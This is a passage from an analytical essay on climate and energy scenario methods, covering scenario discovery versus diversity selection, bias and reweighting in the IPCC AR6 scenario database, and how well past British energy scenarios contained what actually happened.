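Lempert's most detailed example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. Its 2005 plan aimed to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent by 2025, but did not consider climate change. Analysts simulated the plan 200 times, varying six uncertain inputs. Using scenario discovery, they traced the shortages in these simulations to a combination of three conditions: precipitation falls by at least 10 percent, the share of it that the agency captures as groundwater falls by at least 3 percent, and the recycling programme misses its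 goals. They called this combination "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling".

The analysts then compared the plan with three alternatives in the dry scenario and in one called "Favorable Conditions", which contained every other future. Measures that prevented shortages in the dry scenario could lead to over-investment in the favourable one. Investing in efficiency immediately looked worthwhile if the dry scenario was more than 25 percent likely, and the best estimate was 30 percent. The agency therefore needed to judge only one probability instead of a full distribution over six inputs. However, none of the alternatives seemed robust because the estimate was so close to the threshold. The analysts then developed plans in which later investments depend on what the agency observes.

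The three conditions describe the weakness of one plan. A plan without a large recycling programme could not fail by missing recycling goals, but it might run short under different conditions. Eker and Kwakkel warn that scenarios drawn from the vulnerabilities of a single policy can lead analysts to overlook robust alternatives. Grouping all the other futures as "Favorable Conditions" also hides differences between them, and some of those futures might offer opportunities that a better plan could use.

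Hydropower in Africa shows how large such an opportunity can be. *Enhancing the Climate Resilience of Africa's Infrastructure*, a summary of research on seven river basins, estimates that climate change could cost the continent $83 billion in hydropower generation in the driest future. The wettest future could bring gains of $53 billion, but only if engineers redesign the facilities to use the extra water. If the goal is a minimum output of electricity, a dam designed for historical rainfall meets it easily in the wettest future, so an analyst using scenario discovery would count that run as a success and not examine it further.

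Analysts can avoid this by defining failure as regret:

regret = result of the best available policy in a future − result of the chosen policy in the same future

Measured by regret, a design that misses a $53 billion gain can fail even in a very good future. The Israeli study used regret to compare its four gas strategies. The drawback is that the analyst has to run several policies in each future to find the best one, and if nobody thought to include the best policy, the calculated regret of the others will be too low.

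### What a diversity set leaves out

A diversity score has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure whether a plan works. If each of the water agency's three conditions either holds or does not, there are eight combinations, and the plan runs short in one. As with the earlier cube, two sets of four tie for the highest diversity score. The two sets split the eight combinations between them, so only one includes the shortage. Since their scores are equal, the agency could choose the other set and end up with four scenarios in which its plan never fails.

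Scenarios can also be far apart on variables that hardly affect the decision. In the American energy study, two runs could have opposite assumptions about wind, solar, nuclear and industrial technology but the same assumptions about carbon capture, transport and buildings. They would look very different on a score based on unweighted inputs, although Lempert reports that those four technologies mattered less than the other three for whether costs were high. Measuring distance between outcomes reduces this problem, but the analyst then has to decide which outcomes matter, which is much of the information that scenario discovery requires.

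| | Vulnerability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst optimises | Recall and precision of a rule for failures, with few restricted variables | Distances between the members of a set |
| What the analyst needs | A model, at least one policy and a definition of failure | Variables with a scale and weights; a model is optional |
| What the method produces | A region of the input space | A chosen number of individual scenarios |
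| What it can miss | Favourable futures and the failures of untested policies | The conditions under which a particular policy fails |

The water agency's rule gives only a range for precipitation, a fall of at least 10 percent, but a hydrologist needs a specific figure to simulate the scenario. In a 2017 study, Watson and Kasprzyk picked a few values from the ranges that scenario discovery had identified. Eker and Kwakkel consider this step rather subjective, which is one of their reasons for combining the two approaches.

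### Combining the two criteria

Carlsen and colleagues were the first to combine them, in their 2016 study of climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi basins. They treated the choice of scenarios as an optimisation problem and introduced the selection criteria one at a time to see how each affected the choice. As Eker and Kwakkel describe the method, a scenario is relevant to policy if its extreme outcomes make potential policies vulnerable. Carlsen and colleagues concluded that combining the criteria can make scenario selection systematic and transparent. This conclusion does not address whether dams and irrigation schemes planned with such scenarios perform better.

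The water agency's eight combinations show why it helps to add criteria in steps. Diversity alone leaves two sets of four tied. Requiring at least one scenario in which the agency's plan fails breaks the tie without reducing diversity. But if the plan must fail in every scenario, only one combination of the three conditions remains, and the scenarios could then differ only in the three inputs that did not explain the shortages. A strict vulnerability filter can therefore remove most of the diversity that matters before the search for a diverse set begins.

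Eker and Kwakkel's filter for the lake problem kept only runs in the worse half on all four outcomes. Because the cutoff for each outcome is the median, half the runs count as poor on that outcome even if the town would find all of them acceptable. Requiring poor results on every outcome also excludes some disasters. Pollution brings economic benefits, so the filter drops a run in which the town ruins the lake but earns more than the median. Eker and Kwakkel say they do not propose medians as a general way to define policy relevance.

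They also applied PRIM to the 206 runs that passed the filter. It found a box with 98.5 percent recall and 65 percent precision, which implies that the box contains about 312 runs. They judged that their four scenarios were in line with what scenario discovery might have selected. PRIM narrows 2,500 runs to a few hundred that share a description, and the diversity search can then pick four of them in a repeatable way.

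### Whether the combination led to better policies

The more important test is whether the selected scenarios help people find better policies. Eker and Kwakkel used two measures of robustness for their lake policies. The first rewarded a good average result with little variation, and the second was the largest regret in any set of conditions. On the first measure, policies found under the selected scenarios did better than those found under a single reference scenario, but not for peak pollution.

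The selected scenarios had no significant advantage over four random ones, and the random ones did slightly better in the full counts. The search found 358 policies under the selected scenarios, and 37 of them (10 percent) kept the lake below its pollution threshold in more than 80 percent of years. Under the random scenarios, 53 of 399 policies (13 percent) did so.

Eker and Kwakkel point out that policies with good results on all four objectives make up a larger share of the selected group. But that share consists of only one policy by one measure and two by the other, so one more such policy in the random group could reverse the comparison. They describe a good result as one better than the median "within the group". If each group had its own median, the counts cannot show which group was better overall.

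Eker and Kwakkel suggest that the effect is weak because the town's own pollution may influence the outcomes more than the uncertain conditions do. This is plausible, and in such a model the choice of scenarios would matter little, so the lake problem may be a poor test of scenario selection. They also did not compare the four scenarios with a set chosen for vulnerability alone, because they considered any choice of points from a PRIM box too arbitrary to be a fair benchmark. The study therefore does not show whether selecting for diversity improves on selecting for vulnerability alone. Guivarch and colleagues called for more comparisons and combinations of scenario methods in 2017. A useful comparison would apply all three selection rules, along with many random draws, to a model in which outside conditions strongly affect the results.

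### Users with one policy, several policies or none

Scenario discovery is the better starting point for an organisation like the water agency, which has one plan, a working model and a clear definition of failure. A diverse set might miss the shortage the agency needs to know about. If the plan fails across a wide range of conditions, a diversity search within that range can supply several distinct examples. Adding at least one favourable future would show whether protecting against shortages wastes money when conditions are good.

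An analyst comparing several policies can pool their failures, but the pooled region may become too large to be useful. If five policies each fail in a different tenth of the input space, the pooled region covers half the space. Filtering for failures then narrows the choice very little, and the selection depends mostly on the diversity search. When the decision is between two policies, it may be more useful to find the conditions under which the preferred policy changes. Guivarch and colleagues describe a method for finding these crossover points, with applications to underground water storage and the water footprint of diets.

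Many scenario sets have no single policy to test. Lempert notes that climate scenarios most often provide standard inputs for scientific studies, and that their developers cannot know every decision readers will face. Diversity and coverage are better criteria for such sets. The scenario search of Steinmann and colleagues also suits them, because it requires a model and a list of outcomes but no policy.

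Rule-finding can still help these authors if they apply it to an outcome of interest instead of policy failure. Guivarch and colleagues describe a 2016 study that searched a global model for different combinations of inputs that lead to the same kind of outcome. It found that high emissions can occur with either high or low growth in income per person. A set with only one high-emissions scenario would therefore leave out one of these futures, even though the two could pose very different problems for a government trying to reduce emissions or pay for adaptation.

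Authors who publish a diverse set can also release the ensemble they chose it from. A water agency, a grid planner and a finance ministry could then each mark the runs in which their own plans fail and find rules for when those plans fail. This works only if the ensemble includes the variables each of them needs, such as monthly rainfall for the water agency.

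## What a scenario database is a sample of

Climate researchers have published large ensembles of scenarios that others can search. The clustering study of 1.5 °C pathways used one of them, the database behind the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6). The IPCC reported medians from this database for emissions cuts, fossil fuel use and the year of net-zero emissions, and governments, companies and banks now rely on these medians to set climate targets. But the medians describe only the scenarios that modelling teams submitted. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls the database an ensemble of opportunity, a collection of whatever scenarios were available, with no sampling plan.

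### How the IPCC assembled the database

The IPCC's mitigation authors issued calls for scenarios, and modelling teams decided whether to submit theirs. These calls were broader than those for earlier reports and included sectoral scenarios at scales from the whole world to single countries, according to the Integrated Assessment Modelling Consortium's *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Database presented by Edward Byers (IIASA)*. The finished database has 3,131 scenarios, of which about 2,300 are global.

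The IPCC then vetted the global scenarios against recent history. Beath and colleagues list the criteria, which included carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2019 within 20 percent of 37.6 billion tonnes, and solar and wind power in 2020 within 50 percent of a reference value. The IPCC next estimated how much warming each scenario would cause. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) notes that for its 2018 report the IPCC kept only scenarios that ran to 2100 and reported the types of emissions needed for this estimate. Similar requirements probably explain many of the losses at this stage of AR6.

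*Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (Sognnaes and Peters, 2025) reports how many scenarios remained after each step. The last column of the table follows from these counts.

| Stage | Global scenarios | Models | Share from REMIND and MESSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | About 2,300 | 52 | 27% |
| Passed vetting | 1,686 | 41 | 33% |
| Received a warming estimate | 1,202 | 13 | 47% |

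REMIND and MESSAGE, the two models with the most scenarios, account for just over a quarter of the submissions but almost half of the scenarios behind the IPCC's findings, so the filtering made the imbalance worse. Together with IMAGE and WITCH, they account for 68 percent of the scenarios behind the findings. Ten other models submitted 32 scenarios each. Of these 320 scenarios, 305 passed vetting, but none received a warming estimate.

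The modellers are also a narrow group. CICERO, the Oslo climate research centre where Sognnaes and Peters work, reports in *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* that most of the models come from European institutions. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) found in *Past peak prominence* that a small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate research with integrated assessment models. They warn that climate negotiations may have missed solutions from other perspectives, though they found that this research had less influence on AR6 than on earlier reports.

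In *AR6 scenarios database*, Peters, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) reviewed how the IPCC curates the scenario database. They concluded that the curation method favours particular models and that results from the database may have limited statistical meaning.

### Why a share of scenarios is not a probability

In AR6, 97 scenarios limit warming to 1.5 °C with no or limited overshoot, meaning that temperatures exceed the limit by at most about 0.1 °C before falling back. Of these, 50 (52 percent) reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2100. That share is not the probability that a world that meets the target will reach net zero.

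The share depends partly on the design of one coordinated study, ENGAGE, which contributed 25 of the 97 scenarios and 591 of the 1,202. As Sognnaes and Peters explain, ENGAGE used nine models and about 17 limits on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and ran each case twice, once allowing carbon dioxide emissions to fall below zero later in the century and once not. Most scenarios in the first version reach net-zero greenhouse gases before 2100. None in the second do, because some methane and other gases remain and nothing offsets them. If the researchers had run only the first version, the share reaching net zero would have been higher, without any new evidence about the future.

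The shares of scenarios in a systematically designed ensemble are not probabilities either. *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios* (Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer, 2016) used a single model, Imaclim-R, to run all 432 combinations of two or three alternatives for each of seven groups of assumptions, such as productivity growth and the supply of fossil fuels. It classified the results by how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to climate change. Futures with relatively low emissions and low incomes in poor countries made up 37 percent of the ensemble, while those with high emissions and high incomes in those countries made up 5 percent.

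Earlier scenario exercises had underrepresented both kinds of future, so the researchers chose assumptions that could produce them. The second kind was still rare because high energy demand in Imaclim-R pushes up energy prices and slows growth. The two percentages therefore reflect the researchers' choices and the model's structure, and Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer warn against reading them as likelihoods.

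Opinion pollsters also work with unbalanced samples, which they correct by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. To do this, they need to know the population's make-up, such as its age distribution. Sognnaes and Peters point out that nobody has defined the population that a scenario database samples. It could be all published scenarios, or all plausible ones, including those no one has modelled.

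### Removing one model or study at a time

Jack-knife resampling shows how much a result depends on each part of a sample. The analyst leaves out each group of scenarios, one at a time, and recalculates the result from the rest.

Suppose a database has seven scenarios from three models. Model A reaches net zero in 2090, 2092, 2094 and 2096, model B in 2070 and 2072, and model C in 2060. The median of all seven is 2090, and it depends mainly on model A. It falls to 2070 without model A, but rises only to 2092 without model B and 2091 without model C.

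Sognnaes and Peters applied this test to 27 findings about 1.5 °C scenarios from the IPCC's summary for policymakers. The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Median for 1.5 °C scenarios | All 97 scenarios | After removal | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gases, 2019–2030 | 43% | 50% | REMIND |
| Fall in coal use, 2019–2050 | 95% | 83% | REMIND |
| Fall in gas use, 2019–2050 | 43% | 29% | REMIND |
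| Year of net-zero greenhouse gases | 2098 | 2086 | MESSAGE |
| Year of net-zero greenhouse gases | 2098 | After 2100 | REMIND |
| Year of net-zero greenhouse gases | 2098 | 2084 | ENGAGE |

To judge whether a change is large, they compared it with the effect of choosing a different climate target:

impact = |1.5 °C median − 1.5 °C median without the model| / |1.5 °C median − 2 °C median| × 100

For coal, removing REMIND has an impact of 99 percent, meaning that dropping this one model changes the median about as much as relaxing the target from 1.5 °C to 2 °C. This matters because the 43 percent cut by 2030 became a widely recognised target and appears in the plan governments adopted at Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022.

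REMIND has a large influence because it accounts for 41 of the 97 scenarios and because its scenarios use less coal and gas but more oil than the rest, and cut emissions more slowly at first. MESSAGE has 20 scenarios, but removing it usually has little effect because its scenarios are closer to the overall median. Some findings barely depend on any single model. For example, the median year of net-zero carbon dioxide, 2052, hardly changes if either of the two largest models is removed.

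The median year of net-zero greenhouse gases is unusually fragile. With 97 scenarios, the median is the 49th earliest date, and only 50 scenarios reach net zero by 2100. The reported year of 2098 is therefore the second-latest of those 50 dates, and if two of the 50 scenarios narrowly missed net zero, the median would move past 2100.

Sognnaes and Peters also found that, for 79 percent of all variables in the 1.5 °C group, the median is closer to that of the model with the most scenarios than to that of all the other models together. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem for the most important variables, because many of the others come from only a few models. Among the core variables that every team should submit, the figure is 63 percent. REMIND most often dominates the scenarios with little or no overshoot, and MESSAGE those with high overshoot, so comparing these two warming categories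 may partly mean comparing two models.

A jack-knife test cannot show which median is right, since the removed model might be better than the others. Giving every model or every study equal weight cannot show this either, because the median changes with the choice of weighting. The median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions is 2098 if every scenario counts equally, 2085 if every study does, and after 2100 if every model does.

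### Weighting scenarios by similarity

The IPCC has in effect weighted scenarios before. When its 2018 report described emissions in 1.5 °C pathways, it left out 13 scenarios from one modelling group because their emissions were almost identical. It still used them to analyse other topics. Their weight was therefore 0 for one question and 1 for another. Beath and colleagues replace such case-by-case decisions with a formula:

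weight = relevance × quality / similarity to other scenarios

Relevance and quality each range from 0 to 1. In the AR6 application, relevance is 1 if a scenario belongs to the warming category under study and 0 otherwise. A user could instead reduce relevance gradually, for example as a scenario gets closer to a temperature limit. Quality is lower the further a scenario's values for recent years are from the historical data. Beath and colleagues report the effect of quality separately, so their main results reflect similarity alone.

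The similarity term for scenario i is

similarity = 1 + Σₙ bₙ × Σⱼ exp( −(Sᵢⱼₙ / σₙ)² )

Here j runs over all the other scenarios and n over the variables. Sᵢⱼₙ is the root-mean-square difference between the paths of scenarios i and j for variable n. bₙ is that variable's weight, and the weights sum to 1. The radius of similarity, σₙ, sets how close two paths must be to count as near-duplicates.

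A scenario with no close neighbours has a similarity of 1 and a weight of 1. Two identical scenarios each have a similarity of 2 and a weight of one half, and 20 identical scenarios each have a weight of one twentieth. With a single variable, two scenarios exactly one radius apart each have a similarity of 1 + e⁻¹, or 1.37, and a weight of 0.73. At two radii apart, the weight is 0.98.

Beath and colleagues chose 15 variables that every AR6 scenario reports and divided them into four groups with equal total weight.

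| Group | Variable | Weight with 15 variables | Weight in main results | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2.75 billion tonnes a year |
| Emissions | Methane | 1/24 | 0 | 31.2 million tonnes a year |
| Emissions | Nitrous oxide | 1/24 | 1/8 | 0.898 million tonnes a year |
| Emissions | Sulphur | 1/24 | 0 | 8.48 million tonnes of SO₂ a year |
| Economy | Consumption | 1/8 | 1/8 | $41,664 billion |
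| Economy | GDP | 1/8 | 1/8 | $3,983 billion |
| Mitigation | Carbon capture and storage | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2,811 million tonnes of CO₂ a year |
| Mitigation | Carbon price | 1/8 | 1/8 | $19.9 |
| Energy | Oil | 1/48 | 0 | 35.7 exajoules a year |
| Energy | Gas | 1/48 | 0 | 36.7 exajoules a year |
| Energy | Coal | 1/48 | 0 | 28.5 exajoules a year |
| Energy | Nuclear | 1/48 | 1/8 | 9.74 exajoules a year |
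| Energy | Biomass | 1/48 | 0 | 18.1 exajoules a year |
| Energy | Other renewables | 1/48 | 1/8 | 23.7 exajoules a year |
| Energy | Final energy | 1/8 | 0 | 40.7 exajoules a year |

The main results use only eight variables, to avoid counting correlated ones twice. Coal use, for instance, has a correlation of 0.80 with carbon dioxide emissions. Beath and colleagues clustered the correlated variables and kept one from each cluster. As a result, an unusual mix of coal, oil and gas does not directly count in a scenario's favour.

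Beath and colleagues based each radius on how much different models disagree when they run the same scenario. Those models share a GDP projection, which may explain why the radius for GDP is less than a tenth of the radius for consumption. The weights stay nearly equal if the radius is tiny, because almost no scenarios count as similar, or if it is huge, because all of them do. Beath and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one that spread the weights fairly evenly across the variables.

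### How the weights changed the AR6 results

The new weights move the median year of net-zero greenhouse gases in the 97 scenarios from 2098 to 2088. Among the 50 scenarios that reach net zero, the median moves only from 2071 to 2068. The median year of net-zero carbon dioxide hardly changes. Median carbon capture and storage in 2070 is 13 percent higher in the 97 scenarios and 7 percent higher in the scenarios with high overshoot.

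Beath and colleagues infer that AR6 was conservative about the benchmarks compatible with the Paris Agreement. The median moved earlier under every combination of variable weights and radii they tried, which gives this some support. But the unweighted median is so close to the edge of the group reaching net zero that small changes in weight can move it by years. In their jack-knife tests, removing models or projects changed the weighted median more than the unweighted one. Giving each model equal weight also moves the date later. The ten-year shift is better evidence that the original figure was unstable than that 2088 is the correct year.

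To measure dominance, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration:

index = sum of (each model's share)²

Three models with shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent have an index of 0.44, and three with equal shares have an index of 0.33. The weights lowered the index by 8 to 9 percent for models. For projects, they lowered it by 11 percent in the group with little or no overshoot and 6 percent in the group with high overshoot. In the three-model example, a 9 percent fall would cut the largest share from 60 to about 55 percent, so the dominant models remain dominant. Beath and colleagues also found that almost every version of the weights increased concentration among types of climate policy, so weights that make a database more balanced across models and projects can make it less balanced across policy types.

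### Missing scenarios and odd ones

Reweighting cannot give weight to a scenario that is not in the database. If no team has modelled high economic growth with falling energy demand, no choice of weights will add that future or show that it is missing. Beath and colleagues state that their method does not identify gaps, and they warn that users could develop a new kind of overconfidence if they think the weighted ensemble is complete. Peters and colleagues address missing scenarios more directly by proposing that researchers organise the database around gaps in policy-relevant knowledge, using open and peer-reviewed comparison projects in addition to single-model studies.

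A second risk is that the formula gives odd scenarios too much weight. A scenario that relies on barely realistic technology may have no close neighbours and keep its full weight, while each of 20 sensible but near-identical scenarios gets about a twentieth of that. A modelling team could submit strange scenarios to gain influence. The quality term can reduce their weight, but even a scenario that matches recent history perfectly can become unrealistic after 2040. Judging feasibility would help, though it could also remove unlikely futures that planners need to consider.

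The formula doesn't always give high weights to scenarios that readers would consider distinctive. A MESSAGE scenario named "LowEnergyDemand" has one of the ten lowest weights in the group with little or no overshoot, although Beath and colleagues expect scenarios with low energy demand to gain weight. One likely reason is that final energy has no weight in the main results. The method works more clearly in the high-overshoot group, where the five lowest-ranked scenarios are MESSAGE variants whose carbon budgets differ in steps of only 50 billion tonnes.

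Because users can choose the variables and radii, they can also pick weights that produce a result they prefer. Beath and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ask users to report and justify their choices.

### The case for using large ensembles anyway

Guivarch and colleagues argued in 2022 that large ensembles have advantages over a few scenarios despite these problems. An ensemble can include more models, assumptions and worldviews, so analysts can test a strategy against more kinds of uncertainty. Users can also look for scenarios that suit their own questions, as a network of central banks and financial supervisors did when it selected a set for testing financial stability. Researchers who study modelling itself can use an ensemble as a record of what modellers have produced. One study of solar power systematically searched publication databases for scenarios, which let it compare integrated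 assessment models with other approaches.

Bias here means a departure from the mix of models or assumptions that an analyst wants for a particular study. If only the most optimistic models can reach a strict temperature target, a database will make that target look cheaper than it would if it had results from all the models. An analyst can correct for this with regression. The same imbalance may not matter to someone who only wants to know which technologies have appeared in any pathway to the target.

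The 2016 study of 432 scenarios shows how an ensemble can be useful without probabilities. Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer wanted to find different routes to the same outcome, so they ran PRIM several times. After each run, they kept the scenarios from the new box in the dataset but relabelled them as no longer of interest, which penalised the next search for returning to the same region. They stopped when no new box had a precision above 50 percent.

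The researchers found four combinations of assumptions that led to emissions high enough to make warming of more than 4 °C likely by 2100. All four included plentiful coal and unconventional fossil fuels, along with energy-intensive behaviour. In two, productivity in the leading economy grew quickly. In the other two it grew at a medium rate, but emissions were still high because low-carbon technologies were scarce or energy efficiency was poor. High-emissions scenarios made up 15 percent of the ensemble. The finding that several combinations lead to them depends on Imaclim-R and on the alternatives the researchers chose to test, but not on that share.

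### Stricter vetting in the Scenario Compass

In *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, Riahi, Clarke and colleagues check the scenarios in a newer collection, the Scenario Compass, against more recent data. They compare each scenario's carbon dioxide emissions, final energy, and primary energy from coal, gas, oil and nuclear power with reference values for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. Most values must be within 25 percent of the reference, with a wider margin in 2020 because of the pandemic. AR6 checked total primary energy but not each fossil fuel separately, and none of its checks went beyond 2020.

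Of 1,595 scenarios, 966 fail the check on coal use in 2025 and another 57 have no figure for it, which leaves at most 572 that can pass the full vetting. Scenarios that do not pass stay in the database, but the platform labels them and hides them by default. Its benchmarks use only scenarios that pass.

The Compass also flags scenarios that raise concerns about feasibility or sustainability, and some of these flags have lower limits as well as upper ones. It flags a scenario for major concern if solar capacity in 2030 is less than 2,683 gigawatts, because existing capacity and market forecasts make that implausible. Of the scenarios that report bioenergy, 81 percent exceed the medium-concern threshold of 100 exajoules a year, and 16 percent exceed the major-concern threshold of 245 exajoules. A user who removed flagged scenarios would therefore get a very different sample depending on which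 threshold they chose.

Vetting against 2025 makes the starting point of the remaining scenarios more realistic, but it can also remove futures that are still possible. Many older scenarios may fail the vetting because they assumed coal use would drop quickly after 2020. Some of them could contain a mix of technologies for 2050 that no newer scenario includes. A user who looks only at the default view would not see that mix.

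## Whether past energy and emissions scenarios contained what happened

Vetting compares a scenario with the recent past. Older scenarios allow a stricter test, because many of the years they describe have passed. Analysts can check whether what happened fell within the range of the scenario set. Retrospective studies of energy scenarios have generally found that these ranges did better on totals, such as a country's energy demand, than on the fuels and technologies that made up those totals.

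### The range test

The analyst chooses a variable and a year, preferably before looking at the outcome, and finds the set's lowest value L and highest value U for that year. If the realized value is y, the set scores a hit when

L ≤ y ≤ U

If the outcome y is below the lowest scenario value L, the size of the miss is L − y, and if it is above the highest value U, the size is y − U. Suppose four scenarios put a country's energy demand in 2020 at 210, 225, 240 and 260 million tonnes of oil equivalent (Mtoe), a unit that expresses energy as the amount of oil that would supply it. If demand turns out to be 195 Mtoe, the set misses by 15 Mtoe, or 30 percent of the 50 Mtoe width of its range.

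The analyst should always report the width of the scenario range, because a wide enough range will always contain the outcome. A range from 0 to 1,000 Mtoe would contain it but would be too wide for planners to use. A single forecast has zero width and will almost always miss. One way to judge the width is to compare it with a naive range, such as the latest value plus or minus the largest change over any earlier period of the same length.

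An outcome can fall within the range of a set but far from every scenario in it, as could happen with the grid planner's lopsided set of 0, 10 and 100 percent. The distance from the outcome to the nearest scenario is therefore also worth reporting.

### Why scores for probability ranges do not fit

Forecasters who attach probabilities to their ranges already have a rule that balances width against misses. It is called the interval score, and lower is better:

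score = (U − L) + (2/α) × size of miss

Here α is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome outside the range, split equally between the two sides. For a 90 percent range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range carries the same penalty as 20 units of width. For a 50 percent range, it carries the same penalty as four.

Scenario authors usually don't state α, and the choice of α can decide which set scores better. Suppose demand growth turns out to be 65 percent. The grid planner's narrow range of 40 to 60 percent misses by 5 points, while the wide range of 20 to 80 percent contains the outcome. If both were 90 percent ranges, the wide one would score better, with 60 against 120. If both were 50 percent ranges, the narrow one would score better, with 40 against 60. The ranking changes at 75 percent, and the scenarios give the analyst no basis for choosing a level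 above or below that.

About one outcome in ten should fall outside a forecaster's 90 percent ranges, and if none ever do, the ranges are too wide. When ranges have no stated probability, there is no expected number of misses to compare with the actual number. Counting misses across many variables doesn't solve this problem, because a single recession can push energy demand, emissions and coal use out of their ranges together.

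### How a total can hit while every part misses

In this invented example, a set has two scenarios for a country with three sources of energy.

| | Coal | Gas | Solar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Scenario B | 70 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| Outcome | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Result | Miss by 20, below | Miss by 10, above | Miss by 10, above | Hit |

The total is exactly in the middle of its range because the misses cancel out. An analyst who tested only total demand would call the set a success, but a company that relied on the set to plan its coal plants would have built too many.

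An outcome can also be inside the range for each fuel but outside the range for the total. If one scenario has 70 units of coal and 20 of gas, and another has 40 of coal and 50 of gas, both totals are 90. An outcome of 65 units of coal and 45 of gas is inside both fuel ranges, but its total of 110 is higher than either scenario's. The same applies to regions, where a shortfall in one can offset an excess in another.

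### British scenarios from 1978 to 2002

*Energy scenario choices* (Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, 2016) reviewed twelve sets of British energy scenarios published between 1978 and 2002. The sets contain 68 scenarios in total, adding up the counts in a table in the review's working paper, *Reflecting on Scenarios* (McDowall, Trutnevyte and colleagues, 2014). The researchers asked whether each set contained the future that followed, both in its assumptions and in its results. They also asked whether someone writing the scenarios with hindsight would vary the same factors.

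Seven of the twelve publications reported primary energy demand in full, measured before power stations and refineries convert the fuels. The combined range of the seven contained the actual trend. This is weaker evidence of good coverage than it may seem, because adding another set can widen a combined range but never narrow it. The top of the range came from the government's 1978 forecast, which assumed steady economic growth and rising demand, and the bottom came from two scenarios by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, in which demand fell radically. The review also covered only influential publications, which after 1985 came mostly from government, so the twelve are not a random sample of British scenarios.

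Individual sets did worse. The Department of Trade and Industry's six scenarios, published in 1995 and updated in 2000, combined economic growth of 1.75, 2.25 or 2.75 percent a year with a high or a low oil price. Trutnevyte and colleagues found that the actual trend in demand lay outside the scenarios' range. According to McDowall and colleagues, the range contained the trend at first but not the later fall in demand, which was partly a response to the 2008 economic crisis. Whether a set contains what happened can therefore depend on the year the analyst chooses.

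The widest range came from a set of only four scenarios, produced with the Birmingham Energy Model in 1982. The set combined high-demand assumptions from the government with low-demand ones from a research institute that disagreed with it, and included cases with and without nuclear power. Using assumptions from both sides gave the set a wider range than the department later achieved with six scenarios built from growth rates and oil prices.

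The sets from the 1970s and 1980s all overestimated the role of coal and generally underestimated gas. The research institute's study, *A Low Energy Strategy for the United Kingdom* (1979), roughly matched the trend in total demand but got the fuel mix and the causes wrong. Only one scenario from that time, a Birmingham case without nuclear power, anticipated the growing role of gas. Its main assumption was wrong, since Britain kept its nuclear plants.

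The scenarios' economic assumptions also failed to cover what happened. Even the low-growth scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s assumed more growth than Britain had, and none of the twelve sets included a downturn. Some of the largest changes cannot be scored. For example, the government privatised the electricity and gas industries in the 1980s and 1990s, but no set from that period included ownership or regulation as a variable, so there is no range to compare with the outcome.

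### More than 80 scenarios from the 2000s

The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research organisation, carried out a similar review of later scenarios. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the centre's own early scenarios, and more than 80 by others from 2002 to 2009, with Britain's energy system in 2022. Final energy demand, the energy that reaches users, fell 21 percent, from 147 Mtoe in 2002 to 116 Mtoe in 2022. Only one scenario, the Tyndall Centre's "Red", came close to the 2022 figure.

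*Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up report on a workshop of ten experts, describes Red as the only scenario in which demand fell to the level that actually occurred. Without Red, the collection's range would therefore not have included the outcome, however many scenarios remained. The count of more than 80 scenarios overstates how many chances there were to get demand right, because the demand comparison left out scenarios with no data and variants that repeated the same figures.

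Few of the scenarios described 2022 directly, so the researchers drew a straight line from each scenario's starting year to its 2050 level. This can overstate 2022 demand in scenarios where demand falls early. If demand starts at 147 Mtoe in 2002 and reaches 90 in 2050, the straight line gives 123 in 2022, while a constant percentage fall gives 120. A difference of this size would not bring scenarios far above 116 close to it, but it could change how many count as close. Two of the reviewers had also worked on the Tyndall scenarios, so a review by outsiders would be a useful check.

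The other variables show how much the answer depends on what the analyst tests.

| Variable in 2022 | What the scenarios had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Energy demand of inland transport | About half were below the outcome | About 9% lower than in 2002 |
| Electricity used in transport | All were above the outcome | 2% of transport fuel |
| Electricity's share of household energy | At least 55% in Tyndall's scenarios | 24% |
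| Growth in renewable energy since 2002 | Most were below the outcome | More than tenfold |
| Carbon capture in power stations | Most had it operating at scale | None |

About half the scenarios with transport data had total demand below the outcome, and the rest were presumably above it, so the outcome was near the middle of the range. But all of them had too much electricity in transport, both in absolute terms and as a share. In the Tyndall scenarios, even the lowest figure for household electricity was 31 points too high. The result for renewables is less clear, because most scenarios were too low, but possibly not all.

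The scenarios missed what happened to coal in a way that testing one variable at a time would not reveal. One Tyndall scenario had no carbon capture and storage (CCS), so the set's range for CCS included the actual outcome of zero. But that scenario still burned coal, and every scenario in the review still had coal plants in 2022, with or without CCS. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024 and still has no CCS in its power sector. The set therefore lacked the combination of little coal and no CCS, much as a set that spans two variables only along the diagonal lacks a corner.

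Even Red was right only about total demand. Part of the fall in demand came from slower economic growth, the pandemic and manufacturing moving abroad. Gharde and colleagues note in the workshop report that no scenario explored substantially lower economic activity as a way to reduce demand.

### A grid operator checks its own ranges

National Grid ESO, which ran Britain's electricity system at the time, published a set of two to four scenarios every year from 2011. Its *10 Years of Future Energy Scenarios* compared the ranges from successive editions with what happened in 2020.

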